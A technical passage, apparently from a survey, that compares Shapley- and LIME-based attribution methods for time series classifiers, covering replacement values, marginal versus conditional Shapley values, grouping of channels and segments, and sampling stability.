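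Some off-manifold inputs are unusual but possible, while others are impossible. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) separates the two in census data. Gaussian noise broke physical limits, such as the rule that capital gains cannot be negative, in about 73% of altered records, and preserving the correlations between features did not help. The exact rate is of little use for time series, because capital gains and capital losses are mostly zero, and symmetric noise would make at least one of two such values negative three quarters of the time. But the distinction also applies to time series, since noise with the right mean and spread can still give a light sensor negative readings.

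The choice of examples in the background set can also affect the attribution map. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) tests this by explaining one series from each of four datasets with ten different background sets. Its units, which combine related channels and time segments, gave similar maps each time. However, one series per dataset is a small sample, and similar maps can share the same bias.

### Five replacements on 61 datasets

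Mujkanovic and colleagues compared their five replacements on 61 randomly selected UCR datasets. They trained seven classifiers on each dataset, including a ResNet, and explained five test series per dataset. They averaged each explanation over ten runs.

Their main score is the correlation, over intervals of many lengths, between the summed attributions within an interval and the fall in output when that interval is changed. To change an interval, they look for a real series that resembles the original outside the interval but differs inside it, allowing some stretching of the time axis.

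The global mean and global noise scored best for most classifiers, and beat some explanation methods designed for a particular classifier. The local mean and local noise scored worst. Mujkanovic and colleagues attribute this to the structure that local replacements keep. If most series dip at the same point, the average series dips there too, so replacing the dip with the average inserts another dip. This result is hard to reconcile with the comparison of eight segmentations by Serramazza and colleagues, in which the average series usually did about as well as zeros, and clearly better in a few cases.

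For ResNet, the one deep network in the comparison, only real stretches matched the class activation map, which uses the network's final averaging layer to calculate how much each time point contributes to a class. The replacements that did best elsewhere did not match it. Mujkanovic and colleagues do not test why. ResNet may respond erratically to constants and noise, or the scoring procedure may favour real stretches because it also inserts parts of real series from the same background set. The scoring procedure cannot be the whole explanation, because it ranked the global replacements higher for most classifiers.

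A second score, computed after adding noise to the highest-ranked points, barely differed between the methods. The evidence for ResNet therefore comes from a single score, averaged over datasets.

Splitting the background set by class almost always improved the main score. Instead of drawing replacements from all series together, timeXplain computes one set of attributions per background class and averages them:

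$$\phi^{c} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{\tilde c \in C}\phi^{c,\tilde c}$$

Here $\phi^{c,\tilde c}$ explains the output for class $c$ using replacements from class $\tilde c$ only, and $C$ is the set of classes. Suppose 90% of the background series have both bumps and 10% are flat. A replacement with bumps leaves the output at 0.9 under every mask, so all attributions are 0. A flat replacement gives attributions of 0.4, 0.4 and 0. Drawing from the whole set gives each bump 0.04 on average, and about one in three sets of ten draws will include no flat series. Computing attributions separately for each class and then averaging them gives each bump 0.2.

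The split also keeps the mean from blending classes into a shape that belongs to none of them. The attribution still depends on which classes supply the replacements, since using only the flat class would give each bump 0.4.

Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend real stretches as the default replacement, always with the class split. Their scores were adequate, and the result is easier to interpret because it describes how the classifier distinguishes this series from known others. Mujkanovic and colleagues prefer synthetic replacements when the background series differ widely, because repeated runs with real stretches can then give different results. They suggest global noise when faithfulness over long intervals matters most.

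### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

Real stretches can come from any background series, or only from series that fit the part that remains. The two options lead to different Shapley values. The marginal version ignores the remaining values when it draws the replacement:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

The conditional version draws only replacements consistent with them:

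$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

The first is also called interventional and the second observational. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two agree only when the inputs are independent. Neighbouring values in a time series are almost never independent, so the choice nearly always matters.

A series of two values shows the difference. Suppose the second value is always 0.8 times the first, so $x_2 = 0.8x_1$, and both average zero over the data. The series to explain has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.8$. Model A outputs $x_2$, and Model B outputs $x_2 + 0.5(x_2 - 0.8x_1)$. The term in parentheses is zero for every real series, so the two models give identical predictions on them.

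| Values kept | Marginal, model A | Marginal, model B | Conditional, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 0 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| $x_2$ | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Averaging over the two orders gives marginal Shapley values of (0, 0.8) for model A and (−0.4, 1.2) for model B. The conditional values are (0.4, 0.4) for both. Marginal values therefore give different explanations for the two models, even though the models give the same output on every real series. Conditional values give the same explanation for both, but they assign 0.4 to $x_1$ in model A, which never uses it.

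The −0.4 in the table is an off-manifold output because it comes from pairing $x_1 = 1$ with replacements for $x_2$ that average 0, whereas real data always pair $x_1 = 1$ with $x_2 = 0.8$. Nothing in training favours model A's behaviour on such pairs over model B's, so two networks trained from different random starting points could differ in the same way.

### True to the model or true to the data

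Lundberg and Lee defined KernelSHAP's target as the conditional version, but their software estimates the marginal one by assuming independent inputs. Aas and colleagues treat this as an error, arguing that the explanations can be very wrong when inputs are dependent, even for a linear model. They estimate the conditional distribution instead, for instance by fitting a Gaussian to the data.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, conclude the opposite, that the software was right and the definition was wrong. They treat the classifier's inputs as causes of its output. Setting one input by hand does not change the others, even if they are correlated in the data, so the marginal average is the correct one. In their example, two binary inputs are always equal and the model outputs the first. When both are 1, conditional Shapley values assign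 0.25 to the second input, although the model ignores it.

They also tested linear models, where marginal values came closer to the true contributions. This is weaker support, because they define an input's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model.

The argument for conditional Shapley values is that marginal ones depend on outputs the model was never trained to get right. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict income from census data, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Averaged over the dataset, the marginal Shapley value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values stayed similar for both networks. An auditor relying on marginal values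 could conclude that the fine-tuned network had stopped discriminating. It may well no longer use the sex column, but if it reaches nearly the same decisions through correlated inputs, its users face nearly the same bias.

Another experiment by Frye and colleagues used data that resemble a short time series. Each example has 20 noisy readings, normally all near 0 or all near 1. In an outlier, the first five readings sit at the opposite level from the other fifteen. A tree-based detector found every outlier, and an explanation counted as correct if it gave the first five readings the highest values. Marginal explanations failed about a quarter of the time when the noise was low and two thirds of the time at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations failed far less often.

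The failures come from splicing readings from different sources into one example. If the remaining readings are near 0 and the replacements near 1, the altered example looks like an outlier even though both sources were normal. Replacing a segment with a stretch from another series can have the same effect. A defender of marginal values could still argue that the detector does react to such splices and that the attributions correctly reflect this.

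Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant, for example, wants to know what would change the bank's decision. In a test with a logistic regression on loan data, they reset each applicant's features to the average, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked features by marginal values than by conditional values. The test favors marginal values, which measure the effect of resetting one feature while leaving the rest alone, but it also matches the applicant's question.

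A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares less about any particular model. Chen and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 than marginal values did because they spread credit over the group. Marginal values did about as well with a model that itself spread its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while estimating the conditional quantities took six hours.

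Frye and colleagues prove that, for a perfect classifier, conditional values depend only on how well the inputs predict the label, not on how the classifier computes its output. In this sense the values are literally "true to the data". This makes them informative about the signal but is a drawback when debugging. If a recording artefact always accompanies a disease, conditional values would credit the artefact even if the network did not use it, and an engineer might spend time trying to remove a nonexistent shortcut.

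*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) calls the conditional approach fundamentally flawed when features are correlated, because it makes correlation look like causation. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) tries to reconcile the two versions by separating the model's effects from those of dependencies between features.

Marginal values are better for finding out what a trained classifier uses. Their weakness is more serious for deep networks than for the linear models in these experiments, because a deep network, unlike a linear model, may not extrapolate predictably to an unrealistic splice, and KernelSHAP gives such splices much of the weight. Marginal values are easiest to trust when the inserted stretches look realistic in their new surroundings.

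### Generators that fill the gap from context

Replacing removed segments with values conditioned on the remaining ones requires a model of the data. With 30 segments, about a billion different subsets of segments could remain, too many to estimate a separate distribution for each. A single generator can instead learn to produce plausible values from any of these subsets.

FIT, introduced by Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, was an early version for models that issue a new prediction at every time step, such as a monitor of a hospital patient. A recurrent generator learns the distribution of the next measurements given the past. To score one channel at time $t$, FIT keeps its new value and draws the other channels' values from the generator, taking account of the value it kept. It then measures how much of the change in the prediction since the previous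 step this one value explains:

$$I = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1,S}\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here $p_t$ is the model's prediction from all the data, $p_{t-1}$ is its prediction from the past alone, and $p_{t-1,S}$ is its prediction from the past plus the one new value. If that value explains the whole change, the second term is zero and the score is at its highest.

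Tests on simulated data gave mixed support for the generator. In the simplest test, a spike in one channel switched the label. FIT, which uses the generator, scored 0.87, where 1 means picking out the correct points perfectly. Replacing values with random draws from the same channel's data scored 0.93. In a harder test with changing hidden states, FIT scored 0.17 and random draws scored 0.03. LIME scored 0.01 in the simplest test and 0.03 in the harder one, but Tonekaboni and colleagues ran it separately at every time point, so these scores are weak evidence about LIME with segments.

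FIT measures an observation's effect only on the prediction made at the same time. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2021) introduced WinIT to capture delayed effects. WinIT removes a whole window, because later values of a channel often reveal an earlier one. The importance of time $a$ for a prediction at time $b$ is the effect of removing $a$ to $b$, minus the effect of removing $a+1$ to $b$. Suppose a spike at time 12 changes the output at time 20 by 0.7. Removing times 12 to 20 changes the output by 0.7 and removing 13 to 20 changes nothing, so time 12 gets 0.7. Time 11 gets 0, because both removals include the spike and have the same effect.

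When Leung and colleagues delayed the label change in the spike test, WinIT scored 0.996 and FIT 0.002. On the hidden-state data, however, Dynamask scored 0.28 and WinIT 0.26, so a learned generator is not always worth the extra effort over much simpler averages like Dynamask's.

WinIT's generator fills a gap using only the values before it. This suits patient monitoring, but a classifier of complete recordings also receives the values after the gap, and the generated values may not connect with them.

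Meng (2024), in *Advancing Explainability in Multivariate Time Series Classification through Generative Models*, trains a generator to fill in randomly hidden intervals, while a second network learns to distinguish generated series from real ones. Meng also identifies off-manifold samples as one reason repeated LIME runs disagree. The classifier's output can vary sharply between such samples, so the linear fit can depend heavily on which ones LIME draws.

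Meng compares replacements by measuring how accurate a classifier remains after parts of its input are changed, reasoning that realistic values preserve accuracy. But accuracy can also stay high because the generator restored the evidence. If one beat is removed from a regular heartbeat, a good generator will fill in another. The classifier's output then stays the same, and the removed beat seems unimportant.

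*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes TimeX++, which trains a network to turn the whole masked series, not just the gap, into a realistic one before querying the classifier. Training penalizes outputs that stray from the data distribution. TimeX, the predecessor of TimeX++, instead trains a surrogate model that can handle masked inputs, according to *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026). Off-manifold inputs then matter less, but the explanation is accurate only as far as the surrogate behaves like the original classifier.

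### Two conditions for time series attributions

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) sets two conditions and tests existing methods against them. The first, on-manifold evaluation, requires two models that agree on all realistic inputs to receive the same attributions. The second, conditional separation, requires an input to get 0 if it adds no information about the output once all other inputs are known. Conditional Shapley values satisfy the first condition but violate the second because they give 0.4 to $x_1$ in model A. Marginal values violate the first because they give models A and B different attributions.

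The tests use small linear forecasting models with two inputs, built much like models A and B. The first model uses only $x_2$, the second also uses $x_1$, and the third contains $x_1$ in a term that is always zero on real data, as in model B. By the paper's standard, a correct method gives $x_1$ a score of 0 for the first and third models and a score above 0 for the second. TimeSHAP and ShapTime adapt SHAP to sequence models.

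| Method | First model (should be 0) | Second model (should be above 0) | Third model (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

ShapTime clearly fails on the first model, giving a score of 1.27 to an input the model never uses. TS-MULE also fails on this model, but its score is only 0.01, one fortieth of what it gives when the input matters, and a regression on random samples will rarely return exactly zero. Dynamask's score of 0.01 on the second model counts as a success. With a threshold of 0.05 instead of 0, TS-MULE would pass and Dynamask would fail.

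The verdicts on the third model depend on the dispute over marginal values. Gradient scores in the same paper show that the coefficient of $x_1$ has an absolute size of 0.50 in the second model and 0.25 in the third. The KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP and TS-MULE scores also have a ratio of about two to one, so all three methods track how strongly the function responds to $x_1$. Janzing and colleagues would call that the correct answer, just as they would accept −0.4 for model B.

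One of the paper's theorems conflicts with the paper's table. According to the theorem, both marginal and conditional SHAP must give $x_1$ a non-zero value in a model like the first, but KernelSHAP's score for $x_1$ in that model is 0.00. This score is correct for marginal values because the coefficient of $x_1$ is zero. The calculation supporting the theorem uses the expected output given $x_1$ alone. This is a conditional quantity, although the paper uses the word "marginal", so the argument does not apply to KernelSHAP as people normally run it.

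Conditional separation is also too strict when one input determines the other exactly, as in the data for the third model. Each input is then redundant once the other is known, so both must get an attribution of 0, even though together they account for the whole prediction. No method whose attributions add up to the difference from the baseline can satisfy this requirement.

FIT and WinIT avoid every false credit in the table, but they also miss the one case in which the model uses $x_1$, so a method that always returned 0 would have the same scores. The paper still presents them, along with Dynamask, as the most promising starting point because their replacements stay closer to realistic data. These results show that realistic replacements can prevent false credit, but not that they identify the inputs a model depends on.

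## Several channels and long recordings

With several channels, an attribution can show which signal mattered, when it mattered, or both. The finest division treats each *cell* (one channel at one time step) as its own unit. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) explains forecasts from 24 hourly readings of 14 weather variables, which gives 336 cells and $2^{336}$ masks, or about $10^{101}$. A ten-second ECG with 12 leads and 100 readings per second has 12,000 cells.

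### Which unit answers which question

Coarser units reduce the number of units to score, but they also change what the scores measure. The table uses the weather example, with the day split into four six-hour windows and, in one row, the 14 channels sorted into five groups.

| Unit | Number of units | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Whole channel | 14 | Which signal mattered? |
| Time window shared by all channels | 4 | When did the evidence occur? |
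| One channel in one window | 56 | Which signal mattered, and roughly when? |
| Group of channels in one window | 20 | Which signals mattered together, and roughly when? |
| Cell | 336 | Which signal mattered at which hour? |

Adding up the Shapley values of individual cells generally gives different numbers from computing values for coarser units, such as whole channels, directly. Suppose channel 1 has an early and a late bump, channel 2 has one late bump, and the classifier outputs 0.9 if any bump is present and 0.1 otherwise. With one unit per bump, each bump gets a Shapley value of 0.27, so channel 1 totals 0.53 and channel 2 gets 0.27. With whole channels as units, either channel alone is enough for an output of 0.9, so each gets 0.4.

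Each set of values adds up to 0.8, but the masks differ: when the units are whole channels, no mask keeps one of channel 1's bumps and removes the other. Summing the bump values gives channel 1 more credit because it contains the evidence twice. The whole-channel values give both channels equal credit because either can substitute for the other. Someone deciding which sensor to keep needs the whole-channel values.

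Summed cell values can differ greatly from Shapley values computed for whole channels. Zhao and colleagues simulated eight channels, two of which were noisy copies of the signal that determined the target. They measured how much the forecast worsened without both copies and compared this with the total attribution each method gave the pair. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, the summed cell values came to 104% of the measured loss. Exact Shapley values for whole channels came to 347% on average, varied widely between random seeds, and split the credit unevenly between the copies. They point to the different masks and to off-manifold inputs as explanations, since removing the entire history of one copy while keeping the other produces a combination that the data never contain.

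### Merging the distant past

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) adapts KernelSHAP to recurrent classifiers and applies it to a GRU that detects bank account takeovers from a customer's history of logins, settings changes and transactions. An event-level explanation removes all channels at one time step, and a feature-level explanation removes one channel at every step. Both replace the removed values with the channel's average over the training data.

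Earlier uses of SHAP on recurrent networks had altered only the latest event and left the hidden state unchanged, so they could not attribute any of the score to earlier events. In the fraud data, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score on average and the earlier events for the rest. In one sequence, the latest transaction contributed only 0.001 to a score of 0.84. The model had already detected the takeover from a change of account settings, a login and a transaction shortly before, a pattern well known to fraud analysts.

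The median sequence had about 139 events, and 32,000 sampled masks cover a vanishing share of $2^{139}$. TimeSHAP therefore merges old events into one unit. It splits the sequence into an older and a newer part, treats them as the only two units, and computes the older part's Shapley value from four masks:

$$w_{\text{old}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{old}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{all}) - v(\text{new})\big]$$

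The split starts just before the latest event and moves back one event at a time. Once $|w_{\text{old}}|$ falls below a set tolerance, all events before the split become one unit.

With a tolerance of 0.025, the median length fell to 14 events, and the share of sequences short enough for an exact calculation rose from 10% to 58%. Over ten runs, the standard deviation of the attributions, divided by their mean, fell from 1.71 to 0.98. At 0.98, the attributions still vary between runs by about as much as their average size. Events with attributions near zero may account for part of this, because dividing by a tiny mean inflates the ratio. If so, merging those events would lower the ratio even if the important attributions were no more stable.

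For cells, TimeSHAP similarly finds the most important events and channels, treats each cell where they cross as a separate unit, and groups the rest. In an example from Bento and colleagues with 60 events and 10 channels, two events and three channels are important, so the 600 cells reduce to 13 units: six single cells, one unit for the remainder of each important event and channel (five in total), one for the merged past and one for everything else. An important cell outside the six crossings would be grouped with others and get no score of its own.

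Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues object in *WindowSHAP* that TimeSHAP assumes the earliest steps matter least. This is not quite fair, because TimeSHAP tests the older part before merging it, and an important early event will normally prevent the merge. But the sequence then stays long and the method saves little computation, which is a drawback for complete recordings such as heartbeats, where the decisive stretch can be anywhere. The test can also miss early events whose opposite effects cancel, like those of the two halves of a coarse slice, and TimeSHAP then merges them.

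### Windows within each channel

WindowSHAP treats each channel within each time window as one unit. Its simplest version uses windows of fixed length. In hospital records with 62 channels over 120 hours, ten-hour windows reduce 7,440 cells to 744 units, and Nayebi and colleagues report that CPU time fell by 80% compared with KernelSHAP on single cells. All channels share the same window length, although a laboratory value that changes once a day probably doesn't need the same time resolution as a heart rate.

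Fixed borders can split a pattern, so a second version slides a window along the series. At each position, every channel has two units, the part inside the window and the part outside. A time point's attribution is the average attribution of the windows that contain it, divided by the window length. Each position is a separate calculation, so the attributions need not add up to the difference from the baseline. For a single channel, this is the two-player scheme that Skandali uses, and three interchangeable bumps again get 0.4 each.

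The dynamic version starts with one window per channel, halves every window whose Shapley value exceeds a threshold, and repeats until no window exceeds it or the number of windows reaches a limit, which concentrates queries where the evidence is. For one patient in intensive care, it split the heart rate in half. The calmer first half counted towards survival and the faster second half towards death.

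The halving rule has the same weakness as TimeSHAP's merging rule. If parts of a window have opposite effects, they cancel, so the window looks unimportant and is not split. The published rule also compares the signed value with the threshold, so, taken literally, it never splits a window that strongly lowers the output. Nayebi and colleagues regard cancellation within a window as an advantage, since KernelSHAP often gives neighbouring points nearly equal values of opposite sign. They are right if the opposite signs are sampling noise rather than real responses by the classifier, but the window's total cannot distinguish the two.

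The WindowSHAP paper tested the method's three versions on recurrent networks for three clinical tasks, with 50 patient series per task. On recordings of pressure inside the skull, altering the points WindowSHAP ranked highest raised the network's loss more than twice as much as altering those ranked highest by KernelSHAP or TimeSHAP. On the hospital records, WindowSHAP and TimeSHAP did about equally well, and on the intensive-care data KernelSHAP did marginally better on one of two scores. The comparison somewhat favours WindowSHAP because a grid search tuned its window settings, while KernelSHAP had no settings to tune.

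### Sensors and groups of sensors

Many applications need one attribution value per sensor, usually obtained by running SHAP on individual input values and summing each sensor's attributions over time. *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) instead groups the inputs before computing Shapley values. It is demonstrated on a scaled-down water treatment plant under simulated cyberattack, where an LSTM classifies each ten-second window as normal or anomalous. A window covers 10 time steps and 44 sensors and actuators, but has 690 input values because categorical readings such as valve positions take up several columns. ShaTS can group these values by time step, by sensor or actuator, or by the 6 stages of the treatment process.

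The number of sensors stays at 44 however long the window is. With the six process stages as groups, the calculation needs only 64 masks and is exact for a given background set. Each mask still requires 500 queries, one per background series, for a total of 32,000. When there are more groups, ShaTS samples masks separately for each number of groups present, and draws more masks for the larger numbers.

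Franco de la Peña and colleagues report that ShaTS located the affected devices more precisely than standard SHAP while using less time and memory. They attribute the precision to keeping the readings in time order. Replacing a sensor's whole stretch of readings avoids jumps within that sensor's signal, but it can leave a flow meter showing moving water next to a valve that the other readings show is closed. Grouping by process stage reduces such contradictions because all the devices in a stage are replaced together.

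ShaTS needs someone who knows the plant to define the stages, whereas *GroupSegment-SHAP* derives groups from the data. It measures the statistical dependence, including non-linear dependence, between every two channels in the training set and clusters the channels by how strongly they depend on each other. In a 12-lead ECG, this paired lead V2 with V3 and V4 with V5, which sit next to each other on the chest. It then divides each group's recording into segments at the times when the distribution of values shifts. A unit is one group of channels during one segment. Across its datasets, this produced on average 96.9% fewer units than using cells.

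In deletion tests on a recurrent network, the units of GroupSegment-SHAP led to the largest increases in loss on all four datasets. On smartphone motion data, GroupSegment-SHAP scored 3.96, compared with 3.45 for the next-best method and 0.52 for KernelSHAP on single cells. On the ECGs, the scores were 0.171, 0.132 and 0.066, in the same order.

In an ablation on electricity transformer data, the complete method scored 25.9. Replacing its segment borders with equal windows lowered the score to 23.3, and removing the channel groups lowered it to 18.2. Making both changes gave 20.8, so the data-driven borders helped only when the channels were grouped. Grouping the channels therefore seems to matter more than where the borders fall, at least on this forecasting task. However, the dependence between channels is a property of the data, and a classifier may use two closely related leads for entirely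 different purposes.

On the same transformer data, GroupSegment-SHAP was on average 3.38 times as fast as TimeSHAP. At the largest budget, it took 0.47 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.026 for KernelSHAP, but the two methods' budgets may not be equal. GroupSegment-SHAP defines its budget as a number of random orders, and 50 orders through about 24 units take roughly 1,200 queries. For KernelSHAP, 50 masks would provide far fewer queries than the 896 coefficients it has to estimate. If the deletion tests used similar budgets, KernelSHAP's low scores partly reflect a lack of samples.

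Using fewer units also does not always make a method faster. When Zhao and colleagues timed several methods on simulated data, GroupSegment-SHAP needed only about 800 model evaluations but took 64 seconds, most of it spent building the units. WindowSHAP took 0.2 seconds for 25,000 evaluations, and TempShap took 0.5 seconds for 111,000.

Quality comparisons also depend on the test signal, and each method did best on evidence shaped like its own units. Zhao and colleagues planted evidence in two channels, three time steps long in each. TempShap's cells found both places, while GroupSegment-SHAP's blocks could not separate them. In the simulated test in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, the evidence was a block of related channels, and the method's own units recovered it best, an advantage the paper acknowledges.

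### Why two runs disagree

LIME and KernelSHAP draw masks at random, so two runs on the same series can give different maps. The maps differ because the linear model cannot reproduce interactions between units, and its errors depend on which masks were drawn. If the output were exactly a sum of separate effects from $d$ units, any $d+1$ masks that determine the coefficients would give the same map, provided the fit had no complexity penalty.

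The original two-bump series shows how severe this can be. If LIME at $q = 0.1$ draws masks in proportion to their weight, it removes each unit with probability 1/11. Only a mask that removes both A and B reveals that the bumps matter, and fewer than one mask in a hundred removes both. In 44% of runs with 100 masks, no mask removes both, so LIME returns 0 for every unit. In the other runs, it returns positive values for the bumps.

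For Shapley values, the error is easiest to calculate when the sampling uses random orders. One order through $d$ units takes $d+1$ queries and yields one contribution per unit. If a unit's contribution has standard deviation $\sigma$ across orders, the average over $m$ independent orders has a standard error of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Bump A contributes 0.8 in half of all orders and 0 in the other half, so $\sigma = 0.4$. A standard error of 0.04 requires 100 orders, and 0.01 requires 1,600. With 30 units, 1,600 orders require almost 50,000 queries. Finer units require even more, because each order takes more queries and smaller values need a smaller standard error.

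### Weights too small for the computer

Villani and colleagues also found that for long windows the KernelSHAP weights become too small for the computer to represent, because the formula has a binomial coefficient in its denominator. With 336 units, a mask that keeps half of them has a weight of about $10^{-102}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Double precision can represent this weight, but with a little over 1,000 units the binomial coefficient exceeds the largest number the format can represent.

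Villani and colleagues conclude that KernelSHAP becomes infeasible for long windows. That is too strong, because software can avoid the tiny numbers. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ masks with $k$ units present, so their combined weight is

$$\binom{d}{k}\,\pi(k) = \frac{d-1}{k\,(d-k)}$$

The binomial coefficient cancels in the combined weights. A program can draw the number of units from these weights, choose that many units at random, and weight all errors equally in the regression. This prevents the underflow but does not change the sampling error.

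Their own alternative, Time Consistent SHAP, uses far fewer masks. It starts with whole-channel Shapley values, then fixes ever longer stretches from the beginning of the window at their observed values and recalculates. The attribution of a channel at time $t$ is the amount by which its value falls when step $t$ becomes fixed:

$$\beta(t,i) = \phi(t,i) - \phi(t+1,i)$$

For the weather data, this means sampling from about 390,000 masks ($24 \times 2^{14}$) instead of $2^{336}$. These attributions add up over time to the whole-channel values, unlike KernelSHAP's cell values.

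The three-bump example shows the drawback of this method. Fixing the early part keeps channel 1's early bump in place, so the output stays at 0.9 whatever happens later. Both channels' attributions for the later period therefore fall from 0.4 to 0, and channel 2's entire 0.4 goes to the early period, when that channel is flat. On household electricity data, Villani and colleagues found striking differences between this method and a time series version of KernelSHAP, but did not establish which came closer to what the network used.

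### Pairing each order with its reverse

TempShap reduces sampling error by running through every random order a second time in reverse. It attributes a forecast's error, not the forecast itself. Its payoff for a set $S$ of cells is the negative squared error,

$$v(S) = -\big(y - \hat{y}_S\big)^2$$

where $y$ is the value that later occurred and $\hat{y}_S$ is the forecast with only the cells in $S$ present. A positive attribution means that a cell made the forecast more accurate. The argument for pairing holds for any payoff, including a class probability.

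Any payoff is a sum of a constant, effects of single units, interactions between two units, and interactions among three or more. The effect of a single unit is the same in every order. An interaction between two units appears when the later of the two returns, so a single order gives all of it to one unit and none to the other. The reverse order swaps them. Averaging the two orders therefore gives each unit exactly half, whichever order the computer drew. With $a_c$ for the effect of unit $c$ alone and $a_{cj}$ for its interaction with unit $j$, the paired contribution is

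$$\bar{\Delta}_c = a_c + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq c} a_{cj} + \text{terms from three or more units}$$

Only the last part is random.

In the two-bump series, A alone adds 0.8, B alone adds 0.8, and their interaction is −0.8 because the second bump adds nothing. Averaged over any order and its reverse, A's contribution is always $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$, which is its exact Shapley value. With three interchangeable bumps, some noise remains because a bump gets 0.4 if it comes first or last and 0 if it comes in the middle. Pairing still halves the variance compared with two independent orders, reducing the standard deviation from 0.27 to 0.19.

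One pair of orders gives TempShap's exact answer for a linear forecaster, because the forecast is a sum of separate effects and squaring a sum produces only single terms and products of two terms. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this with DLinear, a linear model. For two neural networks, they compared pairs against the same number of independent orders. The table gives the error relative to a reference computed from 128 pairs.

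| Forecaster and data | 1 pair | 2 independent orders | 32 pairs | 64 independent orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear, weather | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| LSTM, weather | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Transformer, exchange rates | 1.75 | 1.64 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Pairing cut the error by more than half for the LSTM but made little difference for the transformer on exchange rates. It may or may not help with a deep classifier, since softmax saturation and repeated patterns create interactions among many units. However, it requires no extra computation and can reduce the error substantially.

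KernelSHAP has an equivalent, which is to query each mask together with its complement, the mask that keeps exactly the units the first one removes. Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, build on the fact that Shapley values depend only on half the difference between the two outputs,

$$v_{\text{odd}}(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(z) - v(\bar{z})\big]$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the complement of $z$. The part of the output that is the same for a mask and its complement contributes nothing. In that part, a unit's gain on joining one set equals its loss on joining the complementary one, and the two have equal weight in the Shapley formula.

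ShapleyOG combines this pairing with a statistical model that chooses the next pair of masks from the results so far. On 14 explanation tasks with 14 to 111 units, none of them time series, it had the lowest average error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 queries. It needed up to about half as many queries as the best method with a fixed sampling scheme. Choosing masks takes time, so the method saves time overall when a query takes about a tenth of a second or longer. At a hundredth of a second, a simpler paired method reached the same accuracy sooner. For small convolutional classifiers that process many altered series at once, queries will often be fast enough that the simpler method is quicker.

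### Checking whether a map is stable

The direct check is to repeat the explanation with new random masks while keeping the series, classifier, units, replacement and background set the same. Any differences are then sampling error. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, score $R$ repeated explanations $E_1, \dots, E_R$ of tabular data by their average pairwise cosine similarity:

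$$\text{Stability} = \frac{1}{\binom{R}{2}}\sum_{r<r'} \cos(E_r, E_{r'})$$

A score of 1 means that all runs give the same proportions between units, but one dominant unit can keep the score high even when runs disagree about the rest. Attributions of (0.4, 0.02, 0.05) and (0.4, 0.05, 0.02) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although the second and third units have swapped values. The standard deviation of each unit's value across runs is more informative because it shows whether the gap between two units is larger than the noise.

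Some summaries of a map also need more pairs than others to become accurate. Zhao and colleagues repeated their calculations with eight random seeds for nine combinations of dataset and model. At 32 pairs, the time profile of the most important channel was close to the reference in eight of the nine combinations, but the detailed profile for the exchange-rate transformer remained uncertain. The average time at which a channel mattered was mostly accurate to within a quarter of a step after a single pair, whereas the values of individual cells were still improving at 64 pairs. A map can therefore support a claim about the first or second half of a recording with far fewer pairs than a claim about a particular cell.

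Fixing the random seed makes runs agree but doesn't make them more accurate, because each run repeats the same error. Some LIME variants have a similar weakness. DLIME replaces random sampling with a fixed choice based on clusters in the data, which may miss subtle patterns in the model, as Bouyahia and Kalogeratos note. BayLIME stabilizes the coefficients with prior assumptions about them, which can bias the results if they are wrong. Using more queries is safer, though using coarser units takes less computation if the question allows it.

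## Classes that depend on frequency, statistics or context

Each unit so far has been a segment, a channel, or a stretch of one channel, so switching units off can show where the evidence is. But some classes depend on properties with no position, such as how fast a signal oscillates or whether it rises overall.

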